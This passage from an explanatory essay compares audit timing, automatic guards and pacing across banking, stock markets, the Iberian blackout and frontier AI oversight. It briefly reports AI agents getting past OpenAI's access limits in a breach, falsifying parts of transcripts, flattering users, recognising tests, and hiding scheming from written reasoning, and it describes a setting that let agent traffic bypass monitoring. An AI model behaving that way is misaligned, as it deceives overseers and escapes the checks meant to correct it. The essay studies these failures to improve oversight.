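Customers may also want less from banks in late December, and the ECB (2023) notes that such seasonal falls in demand can also make year-end figures misleading. Three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told supervisors that the evidence of window dressing was not robust. This is hard to accept for derivatives, because lower demand in December should affect banks near a threshold about as much as other banks, and it doesn't explain why the two groups' behaviour diverged after 2016.

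The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, has moved towards using averages. In 2019 it asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar deals under one of its rules. In March 2024 it proposed calculating most of the figures behind the importance score as averages over the year, and considered daily, month-end and quarter-end values. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October.

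A daily average is much harder to distort than an average of quarter-end values. If a bank cuts its repos by 25% for the last five of 250 working days, its year-end figure falls by 25% but its daily average falls by only 0.5%. An average of four quarter-end values would still fall by about 16%, using the estimates above, because the bank could dress all four. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reports that the committee expected daily averages to remove the incentive, and some evidence from a related rule supports this. Some countries require daily averages under that rule, while EU banks may use quarter-end figures, and a study by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues found that EU banks withdraw from repo markets much more at quarter-end.

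But a daily average can hide a brief period of danger, as the fraud detector's monthly average can. If a bank tripled its repos for five days, its daily average would rise by only 4%.

### Fixed, random, triggered and continuous audits

An inspector can also keep the date of an inspection secret. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when this is worthwhile. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when people believe its quality is high, and only a costly inspection reveals its actual quality.

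If inspection dates are fixed, the firm has a strong reason to make an effort as an inspection approaches and little reason just after it. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort, the cheapest policy is to make an inspection equally likely every day. But a random inspection may come soon after the previous one, when the regulator still has a good idea of the firm's quality and learns little. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, long enough for its knowledge to become out of date.

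When both aims matter, the best policy is to leave each firm alone for a set period after an inspection. The regulator then inspects some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random times afterwards.

By contrast, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find in *Relational enforcement* that periodic inspections achieve the highest compliance when firms can report their own violations. The inspector suspends these inspections while a firm admits to a problem. One reason for the difference is that Varas and colleagues' regulator can commit to a random schedule in advance, while an inspector who can't may be tempted to skip a costly visit.

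Random dates also prevent a false slow cycle, because readings of the ten-month swing taken at irregular intervals look like noise. But they delay the detection of lasting faults. The table assumes an average of one audit a year for the first three options, and that an audit finds any fault that is present.

| When the auditor looks | Average wait for a lasting fault | Longest wait | Main weakness |
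|---|---|---|---|
| On the same date every year | 6 months | 12 months | Firms can prepare |
| On one random day in each calendar year | 7 months | Almost 24 months | A firm inspected in January is safe until next January |
| With the same chance every day | 12 months | No limit | More than a third of lasting faults wait over a year |
| After each reported change | Near zero if the change caused the fault | No limit for other faults | Slow drift triggers nothing |
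| Continuously | Near zero if the monitoring can detect the fault | No limit for other faults | High cost, and auditors may grow too close to the firm |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares how the options would work in practice for AI developers. Surprise visits are harder to arrange at a developer than at a restaurant, because the developer may have to vet the auditors, supervise their access to secret systems, or even pause a training run. Audits triggered by a change need a clear list of triggers, such as a large gain in capability or new permissions for AI agents, and the developer has to report when one happens. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, come only after harm has occurred.

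Combining scheduled audits with audits triggered by changes can shorten the average wait before a fault is found. If 80% of lasting faults come from changes that trigger an immediate audit, and a yearly audit finds the rest, the average wait falls from six months to a little over one month, though the longest is still a year.

### When the auditor can read the whole record

The calculation of blind spots assumes that an audit shows only the system's state on that day. But an auditor who reads a complete log of the year in December can see an 18-day fault in March, and can follow the ten-month cycle without mistaking it for a five-year one. This is a good objection to applying the sampling theorem to audits, because the sampling interval is then the time between log entries, not the time between audits.

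The auditor may not have to read everything. Suppose the fault spoils 5% of a system's decisions for 18 days, and the auditor later checks 1,000 decisions drawn at random from the whole year. About 49 of them will come from the faulty period, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of those will be spoiled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends random samples of logs for the highest levels of assurance, partly to detect whether a company has withheld information.

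But the logs have to be complete. METR spent three weeks in March 2026 testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. An auditor reading the monitoring records would not see any activity that took this route.

Reading the records can also take a lot of time and money. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face breach, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They planned two days on site but spent six, and the AI analysis cost roughly $400,000. They had to hand much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

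Logs record only what a system did, so an auditor who wants to know whether last March's safeguards would have stopped a determined hacker needs a working copy of the model and its safeguards from that month. Even a complete log doesn't shorten the wait between a fault and its discovery. If a fault occurs in March and the audit is in December, the auditor learns of it nine months later, which may be soon enough to compensate customers but is too late to protect them.

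### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says no other state with a similar law requires an independent audit.

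The yearly Illinois audit covers whether a company has followed the law and how well its internal controls work. Compliance and controls usually change more slowly than models do. A yearly audit would be a poor way to check the models themselves, because at Anthropic's recent pace of about one release every two months, about six models would appear between audits.

The law uses shorter intervals elsewhere. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new or substantially modified model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends reviewing governance once or twice a year, releases and training runs when they happen, and fast-changing behaviour continuously with automated tools. It also proposes that a safety certificate should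 lapse when a company makes a material change, although there is no agreement yet on which changes are material.

The weak point of the Illinois law is that companies write the more frequent reports themselves. If a company leaves a serious risk out of a February report, the independent auditor may not find the omission until the following January. But the auditor can look back over the year, because the law grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published reports. That makes window dressing harder than it is for a bank that reports one day's figures.

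Charnock and colleagues recommend much more frequent scrutiny, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies continuously and publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting such a team. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Someone outside the company who relied on the quarterly reports would still wait about six weeks on average for news of a lasting fault, plus the time needed to write the report.

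Advocates of continuous auditing argue mainly that safeguards inside frontier AI companies change too quickly for periodic audits, but they don't count the changes. A quarterly audit will usually be enough for a company that significantly changes its monitoring twice a year, but if the company does so every two weeks, each audit will miss the effects of about six changes. Companies could show how often their monitoring changes by giving auditors the dates. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) favours a mixture of continuous checks for technical controls that change quickly and yearly reviews of the company's structure, because continuous auditing needs costly tools and skills that many audit teams lack.

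### Behaviour that changed between tests

The evidence on how quickly models change is better. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. The model may therefore have lost little mathematical ability, but anyone relying on the March result would have greatly overestimated the June version's accuracy.

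Some changes last only days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users excessively, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. A yearly inspection would have had about a 1% chance of falling in that period. Users noticed the problem within days, but more frequent audits would not necessarily have detected it, because OpenAI's tests before release did not specifically measure flattery.

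Behaviour can also change during training, before outsiders see the model. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test 2% of the time at first and more than 20% of the time later in training. They also warn that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, can grow during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing such thoughts down. An auditor who tested only the finished model could miss these changes. Testing versions saved during training would help, and it need not delay a release because evaluators can do it while training continues.

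Random audit dates make window dressing harder because a bank can't prepare for a date it doesn't know. They don't solve the similar problem of a model that recognises tests, because the model can identify a test from its questions, whenever the auditor asks them. Logs of ordinary use are more informative about such a model than another scheduled test, provided the logs cover enough of what it does.

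## Handing the fastest corrections to automatic guards

When a system can do serious harm between two audits, or between an alarm and a decision, only another machine can respond in time. An *automatic guard* is a device or rule that stops or limits a system without waiting for a person, such as a fuse or a program that withdraws a faulty software update. People still have to choose the limits, so there are usually two loops. The guard runs the inner loop, keeping the supervised variable within its limits from moment to moment, while people run the outer loop, watching how well this works and revising the limits.

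Suppose the bank's fraud team installs an automatic guard that restores the previous version of the detector whenever the share of payments blocked stays above 1% for ten minutes. If a faulty update then blocks 5% of legitimate payments, the bank would wrongly block about 17,000 payments, compared with 7 million over three days without the guard. The slow drift from 0.2% towards 0.3% would never trigger the guard, so the team would still have to correct it.

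The guard counts all blocked payments because finding out which ones were legitimate takes too long. But a wave of real fraud would also push the share of payments blocked above 1%, and the guard might then withdraw a good new detector just when the bank needed it.

### How much faster the inner loop should be

Engineers call this arrangement *cascade control*. In an industrial oven, for example, the outer loop reads the temperature and decides how much fuel the burner should get, and the inner loop holds the fuel flow at that setting. Textbooks usually recommend an inner loop at least three to five times as fast as the outer one, and many engineers prefer ten times. A small model shows why:

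rate of change of the setting = K × (target − variable)

rate of change of the variable = a × (setting − variable)

Here K is how strongly people revise the setting, and a is how quickly the guard brings the variable to it. Assuming as before that the error has the form e^(λt) gives

λ² + aλ + aK = 0

which has real solutions only if a is at least 4K. A guard four times as fast as the people above it therefore causes no overshoot. If the two are equally fast, the variable overshoots by 16% of the original error. If the guard is only a quarter as fast as the people, the overshoot is 44%.

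If the guard is slow, people see that a variable hasn't reached its setting yet, conclude that the setting is too weak and change it again. The legislature made the same mistake when it added a second testing rule before the first had time to work. In the model, people also have fresh readings. If their readings are old, the guard's lag adds to the total delay, so the guard needs to be even faster.

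### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of the Flash Crash. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought from it at first, then began to sell, and later passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though the number of willing buyers was shrinking.

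The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash that September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives much of the report's timeline. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Longer-term investors had sold about 80,000 altogether, while longer-term buyers had bought only 50,000. The E-Mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause.

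Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's owner CME Group, told the US Senate that in the last moments of the fall, sales of just 1,100 contracts drove the price down by 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 an automatic guard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any (IFM, 2011). The guard exists to stop falling prices from setting off customers' automatic sell orders, which would push prices down further.

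Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose. By 3 p.m. most shares were trading near their earlier prices again.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return, but it runs the guard and has an interest in saying so. The timing alone is weak evidence that the pause helped, because a pause that begins when prices collapse will often fall near the day's low. The seller's behaviour is better evidence, because its program kept running until 2:51 and sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause, while the price was rising. Since the selling had not stopped, the recovery came from returning buyers. The pause gave them time to place orders and could well have brought them back, though nobody can tell how long the recovery would have taken without it.

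Individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms had their own guards that stopped their systems from trading when prices moved too sharply. Each guard was sensible for the firm, but together they removed buyers and sellers from the market. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, so shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The New York Stock Exchange also had a rule that slowed trading in a falling share. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators initially hypothesised that this rule made things worse because no other exchange had it.

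In response, from June 2010 the regulators had exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From April 2013 the regulators replaced these pauses, which started only after an extreme trade, with *price bands*, which prevent the trade. Exchanges may not execute a trade outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For the largest companies, the band extends 5% either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading for five minutes.

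The new guards caused problems on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, most of them funds that own baskets of shares. Traders could not easily value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading, so they avoided it, and its price could then reach the edge of its band too. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

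### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock market *circuit breaker* halts all trading when an index falls or rises too far. China introduced one on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The index fell 5% on the first afternoon. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes. On 7 January the first halt came 13 minutes after the market opened, and the market closed for the day within about two minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. They said it had drawn prices towards the limit, which economists call the *magnet effect*, and had done more harm than good.

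The explanation for the magnet effect is that someone who needs to sell today, and expects the market to close once prices fall 7%, has to sell before then. Hui Chen and colleagues modelled this mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. A five-second pause gives hardly anyone a reason to rush, because they can sell again almost at once.

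But prices that reach a limit have usually been moving fast already, so a fast move near the limit doesn't show that the limit caused it. China's index also fell by 5% or more on 11 and 26 January, after the breaker was gone. Investors had real worries about the economy and the currency that month, so the breaker can't have caused all of the selling.

Results from other markets differ. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper daily limit, a magnet effect, but they found only weak signs of this near the lower limit. American exchanges reported no significant magnet effect after halting the whole market on four days in March 2020. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses in trading individual American shares broke short-term price trends and helped traders to find a price, but that volatility was higher afterwards.

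The spacing of the thresholds may explain much of the difference between China and the United States. The American market halts for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, again after 13%, and closes for the day only after 20%. On 12 and 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 9.5% and 12%. If its closing threshold had been two points beyond the first halt, as in China, the market would have shut early on both days. Traders returning from the first halt would also have known that it was close to shutting.

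### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Electricity grids depend on automatic guards far more than stock markets do. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. An expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), an ENTSO-E briefing on the findings, calls this the first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

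Grid operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, but a lightly loaded one produces it (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Operators can also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

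The trouble began with two oscillations. From 12:03 to 12:08, power in Iberia swung back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, which Bialek attributes to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia oscillated against eastern Europe in a slower cycle of about five seconds, a pattern grid operators know well.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They reconnected transmission lines to tie the grid together more firmly, cut exports from Spain to France and switched the direct-current link between the countries to a constant flow. These steps damped the oscillations. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), damping of the first oscillation rose from near zero to about 6%, so each swing was about 31% smaller than the last. Damping of the second rose to about 4%, so each swing was about 22% smaller.

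The same actions raised the voltage. More lines were sharing less power, so each carried a lighter load and absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The voltage stayed within the permitted range, so these corrections looked successful, but they had reduced the margin below the upper voltage limit that the grid needed half an hour after the first oscillation began.

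| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly; large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic disconnection of customers begins |
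| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

Most of these times come from ENTSO-E, and the last from Digital Substation, a trade publication.

### Too slow to switch by hand

Spain required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage, so the first cut in output also reduced absorption and raised the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a cut of 500 MW removed about 100 megavars of absorption. A plant that responded to voltage would have absorbed more at that moment.

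At 12:32 Spain's operators had connected about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity, leaving the rest available to lower the voltage. They had to switch reactors by hand and needed time to decide on and carry out each step. ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the remaining reactors in time. The Granada disconnection came 57 seconds after the fast voltage rise began, and Iberia lost synchronism with Europe 22 seconds later. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that reacts to voltage automatically could have helped.

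Other human remedies were even slower. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, asked for more thermal power plants to help with voltage, but the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up. Portugal agreed to reduce the flow of power across the border, but from 12:45 at the earliest, twelve minutes after the blackout.

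Whether people could have acted earlier is in dispute. *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, thought earlier voltage control could have kept the system from reaching the point of no return. Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that the reactors had worked correctly but cannot replace the continuous control that power plants are supposed to provide.

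Connecting more reactors at 12:25 would have lowered the voltage and left more room before it rose too high, even though reactors switched by hand can't follow changes from second to second. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports simulations by the panel in which larger reactive power margins could have prevented the collapse. But operators had disconnected reactors because higher voltage helps to damp oscillations, so they had to balance the danger of oscillations against that of excessive voltage without knowing which would come next.

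### Guards that spread the failure

Power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. On 28 April many of these relays disconnected plants that were helping to hold the voltage down. Equipment near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When its relay disconnected it, the grid lost more absorption than it had from the entire 500 MW cut in output over the previous minute. The voltage rose elsewhere, other relays disconnected more plants, and the voltage rose again. The gap between major disconnections shrank from 19 seconds to about one second.

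Some of the relays had poor settings. Just before the Granada disconnection, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, below the normal European maximum of 420, but the relay measured the voltage on the other side of a transformer. Power Magazine reports that some plants had limits lower than the rules allowed, and that some disconnected instantly instead of allowing time for a brief spike to pass. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the requirements.

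Spain's official voltage limits left little margin even for plants that followed them. A 1998 rule allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the last readings before the Badajoz disconnections were 434 kilovolts at the plants' connection and about 430 in the grid's substation, both within Spain's limit.

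A different kind of guard then made the collapse worse. When plants disconnect, the grid's frequency falls, and an automatic scheme cuts off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The scheme worked as intended, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage. Bialek explains that the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power and their demand had kept the lines loaded, so cutting them off raised the voltage further.

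A lack of automatic control also contributed to the blackout, so automation in general isn't to blame. No Portuguese plant disconnected until 12:33:18. Bialek notes that Portugal requires renewable plants to help control voltage automatically, and that the failure of Spain's grid brought Portugal's down. Portugal also kept its grid below 420 kilovolts, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of these rules. Still, people were too slow to hold the voltage, and badly set guards made the collapse faster. To address both problems, the panel recommends that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically and check the relays' limits and time delays.

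Automatic reactors will also need careful settings. Spain's transformers already adjust voltage automatically, but their designers made them wait before responding and ignore small errors, to avoid needless switching. Removing these limits would speed up the response but could cause the repeated overcorrection described earlier.

### How guards fail, and how it shows

| Failure | Signs | What an overseer can do |
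|---|---|---|
| False trips | The guard acts, but nobody finds a fault; staff start to bypass it | Record the cause of every trip; compare several sensors |
| Guards that trigger one another | Trips come in quick bursts, and each changes what the other guards measure | Simulate each trip to find which guards would act next |
| Limits nobody revises | The system often runs close to its limit, or the limit predates major changes | Set a review date, and review after every unexpected trip |
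| A guard against a different danger | The guard works as intended, but the harm continues | Test it against several kinds of failure |
| Operators out of practice | Staff are slow or make mistakes in drills without the automation | Hold regular drills with the guard switched off |

False trips can easily outnumber real ones. A guard that checks a system every minute, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of tripping wrongly each time, will trip wrongly about five times a year. If a real emergency happens once in ten years, staff will see about 50 false trips for each real one, and may well have learned to ignore or bypass the guard before the emergency happens.

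Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates these false trips if the sensors' errors are independent, but the guard then fails whenever either sensor misses a real emergency. If each misses 1% of emergencies, the pair misses about 2%. If the guard instead had three sensors and tripped when any two agreed, it would trip wrongly about once in 6,000 years and miss 0.03% of emergencies. Real sensors often share a power supply, a manufacturer or a mistaken setting, so the actual figures will be worse. Plants across Spain disconnected within seconds of each other partly because many had similar weaknesses.

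A false trip that does no damage is useful evidence about a guard's settings. Testimony in Spain's Congress of Deputies described plants disconnecting because of high voltage on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. Some of those plants disconnected again in the first seconds of the final sequence. Six days may have been too short to change their settings, but it was long enough to find out why they had disconnected. The panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected disconnection.

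Checking each guard in isolation is not enough to find guards that trigger one another. Albustami and Taha developed a method that calculates how one event would change the voltage at every relay and which relays would trip next. In simulations of several grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian collapse, the method flagged every event that led to a second disconnection soon afterwards. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a live grid, where data on many relays are missing. In Spain, for example, operators could not see most rooftop solar panels, some of which also disconnected.

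Limits also go out of date, even when everyone follows them. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the ENTSO-E report warns that technical rules may become ineffective as the power system changes. A limit of 435 kilovolts was less of a problem when Spain got most of its power from plants that could steady the voltage. The outer loop had revised the limit too slowly or not at all.

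In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, for which they then have less practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reported in 2014 that their hand-flying skills had lasted fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments without the usual automation. A drill that tests only whether staff remember which switch to use could therefore miss the skills that fade most.

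Restoring power in Spain after the blackout also required rarely used skills and equipment. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and grid operators had to supply those regions from neighbouring areas. Lack of practice was only one possible cause of the failures, because some generators were hard to start and telephone systems broke down. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years.

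### Automatic monitors for AI

AI developers have begun to use similar guards. A monitor may check an AI system's actions, its written reasoning or the activity inside the model, and then block an action or alert a person. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. But many of the techniques are new, and researchers do not understand their limits well.

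*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which says the company's current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, knowing what the agents had done, and an alert alone might not have stopped them, since the alert in June did not.

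Monitoring an AI system is harder than monitoring voltage, because a relay compares one number with a limit, while an AI monitor has to judge whether an action is harmful, which often depends on context. An AI system can also mislead its monitor. Henry reports that METR found agents in the July incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

False alarms can also overload the outer loop. If a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will have 10,000 false alarms to check each day. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours. Automatically pausing each flagged action makes it safe to wait for a person, but it also delays the agents' work, which gives the company a reason to loosen the limit.

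Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This shift makes monitors that examine a model's internal activity more important. Anthropic's interpretability team already runs such monitors in production, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

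They can still back up simpler guards that don't depend on judging what an agent is trying to do, such as limits on which computers it can reach. Those limits need monitoring too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had first got past OpenAI's limits.

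## Slowing the system or deciding in advance

Automatic guards take the fastest corrections away from people. Two other remedies leave the correction with people and improve their chance of keeping up. People can make the supervised variable change more slowly, or agree on a response beforehand so that they don't lose time deciding.

Slowing a problem that grows by itself helps as much as speeding up the overseer. A proportional correction that takes six months fails if the problem doubles every three months, but it can work if the doubling time rises to six months or the delay falls to three.

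### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Some stock exchanges slow trading, mainly to end races between machines. When the price of an index future jumps, anyone still offering shares at the old price must cancel the offer before a faster trader takes it. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied 43 days of messages to the London Stock Exchange. They found about one such race a minute in each FTSE 100 share, typically lasting 5 to 10 microseconds, and estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

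A *speed bump* delays orders before they reach the market. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, for a total delay of 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update certain standing orders that follow the wider market. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a speed bump that delayed orders that would trade at once by one to three milliseconds, but let traders post and cancel many standing orders without delay. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that it helped fast traders on Alpha and made the Canadian market as a whole worse, while Lisa Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada found no evidence that it changed trading costs across the market.

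Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* in 2015. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster than a rival then gains only if news arrives in the last 5 microseconds before an auction, which is 1/20,000 of the interval. There is little evidence from real markets. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading during the pandemic crash, so a simple before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret.

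Neither design gives a person time to intervene. IEX's delay is less than a thousandth of the time a grandmaster needs to notice checkmate, and a price can still fall a long way over a hundred quick auctions. These exchanges slowed individual actions, but a human overseer needs the supervised variable, in this case the price, to change more slowly.

### Releasing a model in stages and taking it back

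AI developers can slow the spread of a fault by releasing a model gradually. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and looked for misuse in between. A company can also give an update to a small share of its users first. If the bank had tried its faulty fraud detector on 1% of payments, the detector would have wrongly blocked about 70,000 payments during the three-day delay instead of 7 million.

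However, the trial provides weaker evidence. A fault that affects one payment in 100,000 would occur about 480 times a day across the whole bank but only about five times a day in the trial, where staff could easily miss it.

The company also needs to be able to reverse a release. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is one of the better-documented cases, because the company published a chronology, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked it. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day.

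Staff watched usage and complaints over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recognising the problem took about three days and deciding what to do took less than one, so the whole delay, including the rollback, was about five days. The changed instructions reduced the harm before then.

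OpenAI thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other results looked good. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on a test built to provoke them.

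It can also be hard to withdraw a model that people have grown used to. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with the August release, users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. A rollback also can't undo advice that people have already followed, or recall model weights they have downloaded.

### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, has 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole field of AI, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone.

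Events that month had made the idea more urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that risk prevention could keep up. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the companies to agree among themselves on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

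Two proposals that followed on 30 November were more definite. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on pace. Its main speed limit concerns *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). An agency could lengthen the wait, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

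Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version "as an experiment", a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

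In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of imposing a fixed wait. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for it, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

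The two proposals differ in what happens when the overseer is slow. Under Amodei's plan, the waiting period ends even if nobody has finished checking the model, unless the agency extends it. Under Altman and Brockman's, development stops at the limit until someone accepts the evidence, so a slow overseer delays the company but doesn't reduce safety. That makes their plan safer in theory, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to press for quick approval.

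### What a 90-day wait buys

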